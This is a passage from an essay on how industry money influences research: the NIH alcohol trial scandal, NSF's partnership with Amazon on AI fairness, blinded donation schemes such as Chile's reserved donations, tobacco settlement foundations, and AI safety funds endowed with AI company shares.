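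On paper, the companies would give their money through the NIH foundation. NIH would invite proposals and choose the best one. The donors would have no influence, and a firewall would prevent communication between the two sides.

But the companies had been discussing the trial for years before NIH chose anyone to run it. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) reconstructs those discussions from emails that NIH published after its own investigation. McCambridge, who also co-wrote the critique of Drinkaware, is a long-standing critic of the alcohol industry, but anyone can check the paper's account against the emails.

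In 2013 two researchers approached Diageo about a possible trial. Diageo brought in two trade associations, and other large producers followed. An industry body called the International Center for Alcohol Policies gathered the companies' questions and arranged the calls. (It later merged into the International Alliance for Responsible Drinking, which disputed the study of how industry groups described cancer risk.)

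In February 2014 a wine industry blog reported that the NIH foundation was looking for industry money. A senior member of the alcohol institute's staff knew nothing about it and had to ask a colleague. MDedge quotes NIH's investigators, who found that other senior staff appeared to have "purposefully kept" colleagues and the foundation ignorant. Because the foundation did not know about these conversations, it could not act as a barrier to them.

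The companies wanted to know what they would be funding. Mitchell and colleagues list 14 aspects of the trial that the companies raised, including the number of participants, whether breast cancer would count as an outcome, and how the researchers would communicate any bad results. One executive suggested a narrower age range. The researchers and the institute's staff had to persuade them to pay. Before the trial had started, one researcher told the companies that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe".

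On a call in December 2014, a representative of the drinks company Suntory asked whether the researchers would publish negative or mixed results. Kenneth Mukamal, who later led the trial, said yes, but added that they were not enrolling people at high risk of breast cancer, according to notes quoted by WRAL. Excluding those people was ethically sound, since nobody should ask them to drink every day. But by mentioning it then, Mukamal also told a possible donor that one unwelcome result was less likely.

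The competition for the grant was compromised too. According to NIH (2018), two or three scientists who later led the trial helped shape the call for proposals while the institute's staff were writing it. The staff did not present the call at an open meeting of the institute's advisory council. NIH's investigators concluded that the staff had effectively steered the money to a researcher they had already picked.

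The trial started in February 2018. The following month, the *New York Times* used emails and travel records obtained through freedom of information requests to describe how officials had courted the industry. NIH suspended the trial in May, when it had enrolled 105 people, and ended it in June after its advisers voted unanimously to stop. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said that "so many lines have been crossed that people were frankly shocked", according to *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease*.

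NIH also commissioned a new review of the trial's design. The reviewers thought it had too few patients and too short a follow-up to reveal much about cancer, and its main outcome left out heart failure. The trial could therefore have found benefits while missing harms. The researchers stand by the scientific integrity of their decisions, and the emails do not show that a company dictated any of these flaws. Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies, officials and researchers produced the biased design together. This seems right to me, because a company does not need to demand a favourable study from people who are already offering it one to win funding.

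Before the firewall was formally in place, the staff had helped the companies get around the separation it was meant to enforce. NIH later found nothing wrong with the foundation's agreement for the trial, but that agreement governed the donation, and the damage happened while officials were raising the money and writing the call for proposals. One team already had a large advantage by the time reviewers saw any proposals.

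The foundation's website named the five companies, but the official trial registry named only the alcohol institute as sponsor, so readers of the registry would have had no reason to be suspicious.

Company executives also used their new contacts to press officials about national dietary guidelines and to complain about a grant to study how drinking changes when states privatise alcohol sales. NIH's investigators noticed that the institute had reduced funding for some kinds of research relevant to alcohol policy, but considered such changes normal. Mitchell and colleagues want the reduction examined more closely. Nothing published so far ties it to the companies, but a gift for one study can give a donor access to the officials who fund many others.

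### How NIH changed its rules

In December 2018 NIH set out changes that mostly concern the period before a grant competition opens:

- Outside scientists should not play a direct role in writing calls for proposals.
- Institutes should discuss planned calls in public, and publish records of any workshops that inform them.
- NIH must make the final decisions on a trial's design and its approach to analysing the data.
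- Staff who propose a partnership through the foundation must describe their earlier contacts with possible donors.
- NIH will keep a central record of partnerships that its institutes decline for reasons such as reputation, so that a rejected donor cannot quietly try another institute.

The ban on outside scientists writing funding calls directly addresses what went wrong in the drinking trial. The disclosure rule is weaker because it relies on officials to report their own efforts to court donors, and the officials in this case had hidden such efforts from colleagues. NIH also made its institute directors responsible for checking their institutes' partnerships.

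The rules do not end contact with industry, which would be hard to do because NIH often needs a company's experimental drug, or advice from its scientists, to run a trial. NIH can still refuse money in particular cases, as it did with drug companies' money for opioid research.

### NSF and Amazon

The closest AI equivalent began in 2019, when NSF and Amazon announced a joint programme on fairness in AI, which covers problems such as systems that work worse for some groups than for others. Each would commit up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* reports that the programme funded 21 projects in its first two years. It funded another 13 in 2022.

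NSF did not let Amazon take part in the review, observe it or see the proposals. Amazon received only summary figures, such as the number of applications, until NSF had chosen the winners. The call for proposals also gave Amazon no right to read papers before publication, a right BP had at Berkeley. Researchers had to publish promptly, although they could hold back data and software describing an invention while they applied for a patent.

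After selection, the separation was much weaker. Amazon paid its share of each project through its own contract or gift, rather than through NSF, and managed that agreement at its own discretion. If the two funders split a $1 million project equally, $500,000 would come through an agreement with Amazon. The company could require reports in its own format, as well as calls, meetings and site visits. NSF told researchers not to share confidential information on these occasions, and did not pass its own project reports to Amazon.

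Amazon also received a free licence to use any inventions, and could pass those rights on to others. The licence was not exclusive, so it did not shut out competitors. Amazon's staff could advise a project if the researchers agreed, but could not direct it.

The call shaped the research in less obvious ways, by describing the goal as trustworthy AI systems that people would readily accept and by requiring computational innovation and a lead researcher with expertise in computer science. Someone who wanted to ask whether companies should use automated hiring at all would have struggled to meet those terms. But the call also invited research on detecting bias in systems already in use, and on proving that some definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, either of which could be awkward for a company selling AI.

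The Star's *Amazon's role in co-sponsoring research on fairness in AI draws mixed reaction* (2019) reports that some researchers welcomed the attention to fairness, while others worried about conflicts of interest for people who might study Amazon's products or its competitors'. Critics also noted the separate contracts and Amazon's ability to review budgets and negotiate terms before signing, as VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research* describes.

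Nicholas Weber, who studied research funding at the University of Washington, told Government Technology that corporate sponsors were "more or less piggybacking" on NSF's peer review. He also said that researchers who refuse Amazon's money to avoid a conflict of interest might not apply to the federal programme best suited to their work. Some psychologists similarly avoided British gambling research to protect their reputations. NSF could have deterred fewer researchers by letting winners take their whole grant from public money.

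NSF's main defence was that Amazon would not help choose projects. NSF also argued in *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* that basing questions on real data and systems would help companies apply the results quickly. Both points are reasonable, but the first does not address the complaints about topics and contracts. The second could even support those complaints, since the research that companies can readily apply is not always the research that would trouble them most.

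The critics quoted in 2019 objected to the terms before NSF had made any awards, so their objections are not evidence that Amazon later misused its position. NSF's public award figures include only its own share, according to its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, so outsiders would have trouble working out how much Amazon contributed to each project.

The same call pointed applicants to Amazon's own research awards as a separate source of money for work on fairness. A researcher could therefore win a grant through impartial review and still have a good reason to stay on friendly terms with Amazon.

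### Company money in NSF's AI institutes

NSF also takes company money for its National AI Research Institutes, large research centres that connect universities with other partners. NSF's *A strong S&E ecosystem depends on partnerships* reports that Accenture, Amazon, Google and Intel joined NSF and other federal agencies in providing more than $160 million for about eight institutes in one early round. Federal agencies put an estimated $118.5 million into the institutes in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, according to NITRD's *FY25 National AI Institutes*.

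In July 2025 NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub, in partnership with Intel and the bank Capital One, according to AI Institutes' *NSF Invests $100M in 5 National AI Research Institutes and NSF AIVO* (2025). The institutes study subjects including mental health, new materials and drug development. Neither company is a frontier developer, and most of this work is about using AI rather than examining the companies that develop it, so the conflict of interest is milder than in the Amazon programme.

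The agency may also have much the same goal as the companies. NSF presented the 2025 awards as a way to secure American leadership in AI and linked them to the White House's AI plan. An agency with that aim can run a fair competition and still offer little money for research that might slow the industry down.

NSF has also brought companies into doctoral training. A pilot of four-year PhD programmes with research placements combines $47 million from NSF over five years with commitments from universities and private industry. The pilot is not specific to AI, but students in an AI version might well hope to work for the companies that host them.

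The Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute currently uses a similar design. The institute, a government body, funds outside research on AI alignment, and companies are among the project's supporters.

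## Blind trusts and donations that hide donor from recipient

The NFL could object to NIH's choice of a critic only because it knew whom NIH had chosen. Blinding would have hidden the researcher's name from the NFL, and it can also hide the donor from the researcher.

People use the term "blind trust" for three quite different arrangements:

- An official's blind trust hides what someone owns. A minister hands her shares to a trustee, who buys and sells without telling her, so that she cannot favour companies she has a stake in.
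- One-way blinding hides the donor from the researchers, but the donor may know exactly whom it is funding.
- Two-way blinding also hides the researchers from the donor, or at least stops the donor from proving to them that it paid.

The kind of blind trust that public officials use could help a foundation whose wealth consists of AI shares, but only slowly. A founder who puts a billion dollars of Anthropic stock into a trust knows what is in it until the trustee sells the stock.

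One-way blinding stops researchers from trying to please a particular sponsor, but the sponsor can still choose the researchers. A company could secretly fund only scientists whose methods suit it. This would be industrial selection, and readers would see no disclosure of it. Two-way blinding is therefore more promising for research.

### Robertson's "money blind"

A good drug trial hides from patients and doctors who is getting the real drug, because their hopes could affect the results. The law professor Christopher Robertson (2011), in *The Money Blind*, proposed hiding the money as well. His scheme works roughly like this:

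1. A company pays an intermediary, such as NIH, to have a product tested. It may attach conditions.
2. The intermediary judges whether the conditions are reasonable or would bias the study.
3. The intermediary picks a researcher. The company doesn't learn who it is or how the study will work.
4. The researcher does the study without knowing who paid.
5. Medical journals insist that industry-funded studies go through the scheme. If they refuse, the government could make it a condition of federal funding, or regulate directly.

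A scientist can also start the process by taking an idea to the intermediary, which then asks the company for money without revealing the scientist's name or the design.

The check on conditions matters because a company can bias a safety study just by underfunding it. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 300 people has about a 74 per cent chance of missing the harm, compared with about 5 per cent for a trial that gives it to 3,000.

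A company might join voluntarily because neutral tests would make its results more credible. Robertson (2012), in *Conflicts of Interest*, argues that this gives companies a rational interest in the scheme, at least when their drugs are safe and effective. But the argument depends on doctors distrusting ordinary company-funded trials, and Robertson's 2011 article cites an experiment in which doctors did not discount studies for conflicts of interest. If doctors believe sponsored trials anyway, a company gains little by giving up control. A company with a weak drug would stay out regardless, so journals would probably have to require participation.

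Researchers could often guess who paid. If a trial tests a patented drug, the obvious guess is the company that makes it, although a rival might also want the results. Robertson (2013), in *Unreliable Biomedical Science and a Solution*, suggests that the intermediary would pool funds, which would at least make it harder to link a company's payment to a particular study.

The intermediary still knows which companies the money comes from, and it may come to depend on them. Robertson cites an article about the US Food and Drug Administration, which gets part of its budget from drug company fees. Critics have said that this dependence brought the agency too close to the industry. Three times in a row, the law authorizing the fees required the agency to give the industry something in return, and for years the agency could not spend the fees on studying the safety of drugs already on sale.

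### The secret donation booth

Election money poses a similar problem, and reformers have worked out the defences against cheating in more detail. The Yale law professors Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres proposed a "secret donation booth" in their 2002 book *Voting with Dollars*. Donors would give to blind trusts, one for each candidate, run by the Federal Election Commission. *The Secret Refund Booth* (Ackerman and Ayres 2006) explains that the commission would tell the candidate and the public only the total amount accumulated.

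Hiding donors from recipients is modeled on the secret ballot. Ayres, in *Should Campaign Donors Be Identified?*, points out that secret voting made it much harder to buy votes, because the buyer could never be sure how anyone had voted. Similarly, a candidate who can't see who gave has little reason to reward someone who may be lying about a donation.

The booth only has to make donors' claims about their gifts impossible to prove, so donors can still tell candidates what they gave. Ackerman and Ayres anticipated two obvious kinds of proof. A donor might show the candidate a cancelled cheque for $5,000, but could have secretly taken back $4,900 during a cooling-off period, as the Cato Institute's *Answering Ayres* describes. A donor might also tell the candidate to expect an extra $50,000 on Tuesday. To keep the deposit from confirming the claim, the commission would pay large gifts into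 the account in random amounts at random intervals, according to The Nation's *Voiding Checkbook Politics*.

This secrecy also keeps voters from knowing who pays. The Cato Institute reports that under Ayres's plan, the records would become public after a long delay, perhaps ten years. A research fund could do the same, so that readers would eventually learn who had paid for a study.

It also matters who runs the trust. According to Valdés Prieto (2022), in *Fortalecer el financiamiento ciudadano de la política*, British political parties tried blind trusts for donations, but the party receiving the money also controlled the trust, and the trusts ended up discredited.

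### Chile's reserved donations

Chile was the first country to use a booth of this kind in national elections. Under a 2003 law, a company could make a "reserved" donation by paying at least about $700 into the Electoral Service's bank account. A company representative then went to an Electoral Service office and divided the money among candidates or parties in private. Sáez Rojas (2009) reported in *Partieron las donaciones de empresas a los candidatos* that the office had covered the room's windows. The Service paid each candidate the week's donations as a single sum.

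Under the original design, a donor could identify a gift by giving 10,000,137 pesos and telling the candidate to look for the last three digits. In August 2004, before the first election under the system, Chile changed the law so that the Service held back a random fraction of each week's total, up to 30 per cent, and added it to the following week's. If the Service held back 17 per cent, the candidate would receive about 8,300,114 pesos and could not recognize the gift by its last three digits.

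The economist Salvador Valdés Prieto designed this change and later assessed how well it worked, so he had a stake in the answer. But his assessment is fairly hard on the system. He identifies three ways round it:

- A candidate with only one donor could add up the payments over several weeks, because the held-back money always arrived in the end.
- A candidate could claim to have an informant inside the Electoral Service. Even if this was false, a nervous donor might pay in full rather than risk it.
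- A candidate could refuse any favour if the week's payment came to less than 70 per cent of what the donor had promised. The Service never held back more than 30 per cent, so a donor who kept the promise would always pass.

The third method could miss a donor who gave less than promised. A donor who promised 10 million pesos and gave 8 million would still pass if the Service happened to hold back an eighth or less. But the donor couldn't count on that, and could avoid the risk by paying in full. The method also required donors to find out how much the candidate had received, which Valdés Prieto thought the Service could have prevented by keeping the weekly payments confidential.

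All three methods work best when a candidate has few donors. In the 2005 campaign, presidential candidates received an average of 4.6 reserved gifts a week, while the better-funded candidates for the lower house received only 1.2. Valdés Prieto estimates that the 70 per cent rule would have failed for presidential candidates and parties, which together received about half the reserved money. It could have worked for the recipients of the other half, and he thinks the system made matters worse there by making possibly corrupt deals look respectable. His figures show which candidates could have checked their donors' promises, but not how many did.

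In 2005 the president of a governing party got an official to slip the abolition of the random fraction into an unrelated set of amendments. The amendment passed but had no effect, because it cited the wrong paragraph of the law. Valdés Prieto takes the attempt as evidence that the fraction was hindering corrupt deals. That is plausible, although a campaign might also dislike waiting an extra week for up to 30 per cent of its money.

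Sáez Rojas reported that companies also kept meeting candidates' advisers and agreeing on donations verbally, with no way to check afterwards that the money had arrived. The booth was meant to prevent that check, but these agreements show that a promise could still be worth making.

Reserved donations were the largest source of campaign money in 2013, at 36 per cent of the total, according to Sierra, González and Szederkenyi (2022). MercoPress (2013) reported that three senators had tried and failed that March to get Congress to abolish them. One objection was that a company cannot vote, so it must expect something for its money.

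Chile reformed its rules in 2016 in response to political finance scandals, according to International IDEA's *Political Finance in the Digital Age in Chile* (2024). Moraga Klenner recounts that companies had paid fees or given money to members of Congress who were legislating on matters that directly concerned those companies, including fishing. Fundación Jaime Guzmán's *Manual del Candidato 2017* (2017) explains that the new rules banned company donations to campaigns and severely restricted gifts without publicity.

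Chile's experience is therefore only a partial test of blinding, because a company that pays a politician's fees directly bypasses the donation booth. The tobacco companies did something similar when they ran their lawyers' special projects alongside an ordinary grant programme.

### A blinded fund for AI safety

Nobody seems to have set up a blinded fund for AI safety research, though a small private one could have gone unnoticed. The AI Safety Fund and the Youth AI Safety Institute name their company donors, and Amazon made its own agreements with the researchers in its programme with NSF.

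Suppose five developers each paid $10 million a year to an independent administrator that never revealed whose money funded which grant. A researcher studying small open-weight models would have little reason to guess which developer sponsored her, and a one in five chance of guessing correctly.

Another researcher wants to test one developer's system for monitoring its AI agents. If companies mostly paid for research on their own products, he could guess the sponsor almost every time. The administrator could reduce his chance of guessing correctly to one in five by assigning a donor to each grant at random. But he would still know which company his results might embarrass, and that company would have to know who he was before it gave him access to the system.

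Random assignment does not help with a study that could embarrass all five companies, because the researcher still knows that one of them paid. Adding money from philanthropists and governments would help more. If they provided half the fund, she could not tell whether industry had paid for her work. Such a mixture is possible, since the AI Safety Fund began with four companies and four philanthropic donors.

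Even when the researcher correctly guesses who the donor is, two-way blinding limits what the company can do, because the company doesn't know whom it is funding. It cannot veto a critic, as the NFL apparently tried to do, or send its money to scientists whose methods it likes. This makes two-way blinding one of the few direct defences against industrial selection. Unless the study needs its help, the company also cannot ask for an easier test or delay a draft it has never heard of. It can leave the fund but cannot cancel a particular grant.

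Some of this protection ends when the paper comes out under the researcher's name. The company can then offer the author a job or refuse to cooperate next time, but it can no longer interfere with the study if the administrator already holds the money.

Blinding does much less to stop donors from influencing which questions get studied. The five companies could agree not to fund research on how developers decide to release a model. The administrator could refuse such a condition, as in Robertson's scheme, but it knows who its donors are and needs them to give again next year. An endowed trust would reduce that dependence, with or without blinding.

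A laboratory can't hire staff with money that a donor may secretly take back, so the fund would also need to end the donation booth's refund period before awarding any grants. Blinding doesn't work if the donor and recipient have already made a deal. It would not have protected the NIH drinking trial, where the companies and researchers had been talking for years before the competition opened.

A developer confident in a safeguard might accept all this because, as Robertson says, a favourable result would be easier to believe. It would have much less to gain from research on whether the whole industry should release models more slowly.

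## Endowments and settlement funds

Even a blinded fund has to ask its donors for more money. An endowment removes that need because the donor has already handed over the capital. The donor can still complain about the research but can't withdraw the money.

This works only if the gift is irrevocable, meaning that the donor can neither take the money back nor cancel payments it has promised, whatever the recipient does. Companies use words like "commitment" and "pledge" loosely, so an announcement often leaves this unclear. Suppose a company announces $1 billion for a research fund, and three years later the fund publishes something the company hates. What the fund has left depends on how the company gave the money:

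- If the company handed over $1 billion in cash at the start, the fund still has everything it hasn't spent.
- If the company signed a binding contract for ten yearly payments of $100 million, the fund has received $300 million and can sue for the rest.
- If the company pledged $100 million a year but kept the right to stop, the fund has received $300 million and may never get any more.
- If the company gave $1 billion of its own shares, it can't take them back, but the unwelcome result may have made them worth less.

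### The American Legacy Foundation

The 1998 settlement that dissolved the tobacco industry's research bodies also created a foundation to reduce smoking among young people. It became the American Legacy Foundation and was renamed the Truth Initiative in 2015. It spends much more on advertising than on research, but the companies were paying for work that would hurt their sales, so its founders faced the same problem as anyone designing a research fund.

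The settlement, which the Idaho Attorney General (2018) has published, set out these payments:

| Years | Amount | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2008 | $25 million a year | None; the amount was fixed |
| 1999 | $250 million | For public education; the amount was fixed |
| 2000 to 2003 | $300 million a year | For public education; adjusted for inflation and cigarette sales |
| From 2004, for ever | $300 million a year | Due only if the companies in the settlement had at least 99.05 per cent of the market the year before |

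The payments up to 2008 came to $1.7 billion before adjustments, less than 1 per cent of the whole settlement. *Tobacco Settlement*, a report by the US Congress's auditors (GAO), put the total at $206 billion.

The payments from 2004 were potentially worth far more, since an endowment that pays out 5 per cent a year would need $6 billion to produce $300 million. But a year's payment would be cancelled if companies outside the settlement together held more than 0.95 per cent of the market. Bill Godshall, a tobacco control advocate, argued in *Legacy Funding to End in 2003* that the industry had foreseen this when it negotiated the clause. He was guessing at its motives, although the companies presumably knew their rivals' sales well. The last large payment, of $307.9 million, came in March 2003, according to Youth Today's *The Truth About American Legacy* (2009).

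The foundation survived because its leaders had decided at the outset to spend about half the money and invest the rest. By June 2008, a few months after the companies' final payment, it had an endowment of $1.156 billion. Other recipients of temporary income could build endowments the same way if their donors let them save.

The American Legacy Foundation also risked losing money on its investments. Officials told Youth Today in 2009 that the financial crisis had cut the foundation's assets to about $785 million, though they later questioned the figure. At the time, the foundation was phasing out several kinds of grants, including research grants. It recovered and had net assets of $1.11 billion in 2014, according to its *Consolidated Financial Report* (2014).

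By June 2025 that had fallen to $576.2 million, according to Truth Initiative's *Financial Report* (2025). The foundation spent $106.7 million that year, including $8.6 million on its research institute, and took in $79.2 million, mostly from investments. At that rate its assets would last about twenty years, or about twelve if it lost $50 million every year, as it did the year before. The foundation has kept operating for 17 years since the companies' payments ended, but it is spending more than it takes in.

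An organisation that needs nobody's approval can also spend money badly. Youth Today reported that the salary of the foundation's president, Cheryl Healton, rose from about $246,700 in 2000 to $570,000 in 2008, and that the foundation lent her almost $1 million to buy a house. A former anti-tobacco activist complained that nobody had asked the foundation to last for ever. Gregory Connolly, a public health professor at Harvard, defended its decision to save money, arguing that smoking had been around for more than a century and wouldn't disappear in ten years. That is a good argument for having an endowment, but it doesn't justify the house loan.

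### Who ran it, and what it could not do

The companies had no seats on the foundation's board. National associations of state attorneys general, governors and legislators each chose two directors from their own members. Those six chose five more, all with expertise in medicine, child psychology or public health. Many of the attorneys general had just sued the industry, so this board protected the foundation much better than one chosen by the donors would have.

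But the states had some financial stake in cigarette sales. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*, the companies' payments to the states shrink when cigarette sales fall below their 1997 level. The large payments the foundation received from 2000 to 2003 had a similar adjustment, so a very successful campaign would have cost it some income. In practice, inflation more than made up for this, and the final payment was slightly above the original $300 million.

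The settlement also provided for at least two meetings a year between the attorneys general, the foundation's directors and three representatives of each company, to discuss how well the settlement was working and how to reduce youth smoking further. A firewall would normally prevent such meetings, but the companies had no vote on what the foundation did and couldn't lawfully reduce their payments if they disliked what they heard.

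The companies had more influence through the limits they negotiated on the foundation's work. The foundation could not lobby or take sides in a referendum. It could use the education money only for messages about addiction, health effects and social costs, and not for any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person, company or government agency. The settlement did not define either term.

### Lorillard's lawsuit

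The ban on vilification mattered because the foundation's main campaign, "truth", was largely about the tobacco companies. Research had found that teenagers who resist authority, and are therefore most likely to start smoking, respond best to messages about manipulative marketing. The ban thus threatened the kind of advertisement the foundation had most reason to make.

The foundation was cautious at first. It withdrew two of its first four television advertisements after Philip Morris complained, according to California Healthline's *BIG TOBACCO*. In one, teenagers piled up 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company to represent the Americans tobacco kills each day. In the other, they tried to deliver a lie detector. But the foundation later showed the body bag advertisement repeatedly during the 2000 Olympics.

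In a later radio ad, a man called the cigarette maker Lorillard and offered to sell it dog urine, which contains urea, a chemical also found in cigarettes. Lorillard objected that the foundation had secretly recorded its staff. California Healthline's *Lorillard Plans to Sue Over Anti-Tobacco Ad Campaign* reports that the foundation stopped running the ad and held talks with the company. Healton admitted that some ads were "edgy" but thought calling them vilification was an enormous stretch.

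Lorillard sued in February 2002. It asked for only $1 in damages and denied that it wanted to close the foundation (Chief Marketer, *Truth Comes Out Swinging*). But it planned to withhold a $25.9 million payment until the case ended (Chief Marketer, *LORILLARD WARNED TO PAY UP*). Vermont's attorney general, who sat on the foundation's board, expected the states to act quickly if Lorillard didn't pay. A charity that relied on donations would have had nobody to enforce payment, because a donor who stops giving breaks no agreement.

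The foundation won in a lower court in 2005, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result on 17 July 2006 (Tobacco Control Laws, *Lorillard Tobacco v. American Legacy*, 2006). Lorillard had wanted "vilification" to cover anything that lowered the standing of tobacco companies or their employees, which would have ruled out most of the campaign. The court instead defined it as denunciation that is both unfounded and abusive or slanderous. The judges noted that the teenagers in the advertisements were usually friendly, at least on the surface, and that Lorillard did not dispute the facts they mentioned.

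Lorillard did win one important point, which was that the companies could sue the foundation for breaking the settlement's terms. The foundation, which had never signed the settlement, argued that only the states could enforce the limits on its work. The court ruled against it because the states had made the agreement on behalf of an organisation they were about to create, and the foundation had accepted the money that came with it.

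By then, the companies had only two of their $25 million payments left to make. They had lost nearly all their financial power over the foundation but could still sue it over what it published. The court's reasoning did not depend on the companies continuing to pay, so they can presumably still sue. The court did not decide whether the ban covered advertisements paid for with the smaller yearly payments.

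The case took more than four years and, along with funding cuts, hampered the campaign, according to Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal*. An AI developer could keep similar power over a research fund it endows by requiring the fund's publications to be "fair" or "responsible". The researchers might win every lawsuit over those words, but they would still have to pay lawyers.

### Estimates of the campaign's effect

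There is fairly good evidence that the campaign reduced smoking, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates prevention programmes, reviewed two studies by Matthew Farrelly and colleagues. Both tested whether young people smoked less in television markets that were more heavily exposed to the advertisements.

The 2005 study used yearly surveys of about 50,000 pupils. Between 1999 and 2002, the share who smoked fell by 7.3 percentage points, to 18.0 per cent. Farrelly and colleagues estimated that without the campaign it would have fallen by only 5.7 points, so the campaign accounted for about 22 per cent of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. The 2009 study followed a group of adolescents over time and estimated that the campaign had stopped about 456,000 people from starting to smoke by 2004.

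Both studies accounted for cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control, but the markets may have differed in other ways. Healton also co-wrote the 2005 study. The foundation was separate from the tobacco companies, but that didn't make it a neutral judge of its own campaign. The same problem applies to a later estimate that the campaign prevented more than 300,000 young people from smoking in a single year. That estimate, reported in Truth Initiative's *truth® campaign prevents more than 300,000 young people from smoking*, comes from a study led by the foundation's chief research officer.

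*Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* (Colston, Xie and colleagues, 2021) found no lasting effect on older teenagers. Heavier advertising by truth and similar state campaigns where 18-year-olds lived made no detectable difference to whether they had taken up smoking one or two years later. This doesn't refute the earlier studies, which included much younger pupils, and Colston and colleagues think the campaigns probably worked in the short term. Their measure of advertising also missed anything people saw online.

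The tobacco industry ran a youth campaign of its own, called "Think. Don't Smoke". *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (2009) found that young people who remembered the truth advertisements became less inclined to smoke, while those who remembered the industry's became more inclined to smoke soon. Memory is a poor measure of exposure, because teenagers who are already curious about smoking may notice different advertisements. Still, tobacco money paid for both campaigns, and only the truth campaign, which the companies didn't run, seems to have worked.

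### Flight attendants, the Gulf of Mexico and Philip Morris International

Another tobacco settlement paid for medical research. In 1991, nonsmoking American flight attendants began a class action against cigarette makers over illnesses they blamed on smoke in aircraft cabins. The companies settled in 1997 and agreed to pay $300 million for a research foundation, which became the Flight Attendant Medical Research Institute. The flight attendants received no damages from the settlement but kept the right to sue individually.

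Once the companies had paid, they could not use the money to influence the institute's grants. But its trustees included flight attendants, and evidence that second-hand smoke causes disease could help their colleagues in court. A fund controlled by an industry's opponents can favour scientists whose methods tend to find harm, just as industrial selection favours those whose methods don't. The danger is probably smaller with second-hand smoke, because independent evidence of harm was already strong, but an AI fund created by a lawsuit could easily face much less settled questions.

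After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP committed $500 million, in a series of payments over ten years, to the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative to study the effects of the spill. BP first appointed an advisory panel itself, then agreed with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five Gulf states, to create a research board of 20 scientists. BP and the Alliance each chose ten members, and Rita Colwell, a former director of the National Science Foundation, chaired the board. Researchers could publish without BP's approval and had to make their data public.

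An equal split of board seats is a weakness in principle, as it was at Berkeley. However, BP's appointees in the Gulf were outside scientists with their own reputations, which made them less likely to vote together for the company. The board also chose projects through competitions with outside reviewers.

The Gulf programme ran to 2020 as planned, whereas BP withdrew part of its Berkeley money early, as that contract allowed. BP's situation may have protected the Gulf money as much as the wording of the agreement did. The company had made its promise to five states after a disaster, and breaking it while governments were pursuing it in court would have been very expensive.

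Philip Morris International's Foundation for a Smoke-Free World had much less protection. In 2017 the company pledged about $80 million a year for twelve years, nearly $1 billion in all, to a new foundation that would fund research on ending smoking. Its president was Derek Yach, who had helped lead work on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The foundation had its own board and described itself as independent, but the company was its only donor and sold heated tobacco as an alternative to cigarettes. The World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same.

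The company and the foundation later renegotiated the pledge, and the yearly payments fell well below $80 million. In 2023 they ended the agreement. The company made a final payment of $122.5 million, and the foundation said it would take no more tobacco industry money. It has since renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking.

The final payment ended Philip Morris International's power to cut off the foundation's funding, but by then the foundation had spent six years hiring staff, choosing subjects and picking grantees while depending on one company. Many public health researchers had already decided not to deal with the foundation. If the company had provided the capital in 2017, the foundation could have made those early decisions without worrying about the next payment. It would still have had to persuade people that a cigarette company had not chosen the foundation's founders for their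 views.

### Endowments in AI company shares

The Truth Initiative's investments have little to do with tobacco. In 2025 it held $567.7 million in American and foreign shares, bonds, property, private loans and other funds, so even a damning study of cigarettes would barely affect its wealth. Much of the new money for AI safety, by contrast, consists of shares in AI companies.

A $1 billion fund that spends 5 per cent of its value each year would spend $50 million. If it held only its donor's shares, paid for a study that found one of the donor's main safeguards didn't work, and the share price fell by 5 per cent, the fund would lose $50 million, a year's spending. If it held only 2 per cent of its money in those shares, it would lose $1 million.

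The risk could influence the trustees before anyone does the research. If they think there is a one in twenty chance of such a result, commissioning the study has an expected cost of $2.5 million in lost share value, which may well exceed the grant. The donor doesn't need to threaten anyone and may not even know about the proposal.

Long-term shareholders also have a reason to want bad news early, since a company that learns about a fault can repair it before it causes a disaster. Share ownership is therefore less worrying for research on faults the company can fix. It remains a concern for research suggesting the company should delay its products or sell fewer of them, which might permanently lower the share price.

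The largest case is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company. The stake was then worth roughly $130 billion. A 5 per cent fall in its value would have been $6.5 billion, more than three times what Coefficient Giving expected to give away in 2026 across all its causes.

The OpenAI Foundation has three main programmes, one of which, AI Resilience, supports technical work on reducing AI's risks. The foundation's grants can pay for good research, but they are not arm's-length funding, because the people responsible for them are also responsible for the company. The foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and at the time of the restructuring nearly all of its own directors sat on the company's board too. This matters for recipients such as the Youth AI Safety Institute,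 which rates OpenAI's chatbot. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board, and he may well push for research that is awkward for OpenAI.

Anthropic's wealth would reach charity mainly through individuals. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the company's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Until they transfer the shares, the founders can usually decide when to give them and to whom. A safety organisation that hopes for some of this money therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the founders and to hope that Anthropic's shares do well. The founders can also give their shares away without losing control of the company, because they hold most of the votes separately.

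Some established safety funders have similar ties. Jaan Tallinn, who supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt also took part. Tallinn and Schmidt were two of the four philanthropic donors to the AI Safety Fund, so its non-industry money was less separate from AI companies than it looked. Tallinn has nonetheless publicly called for limits on AI development, which is some evidence that a financial stake need not decide a donor's views.

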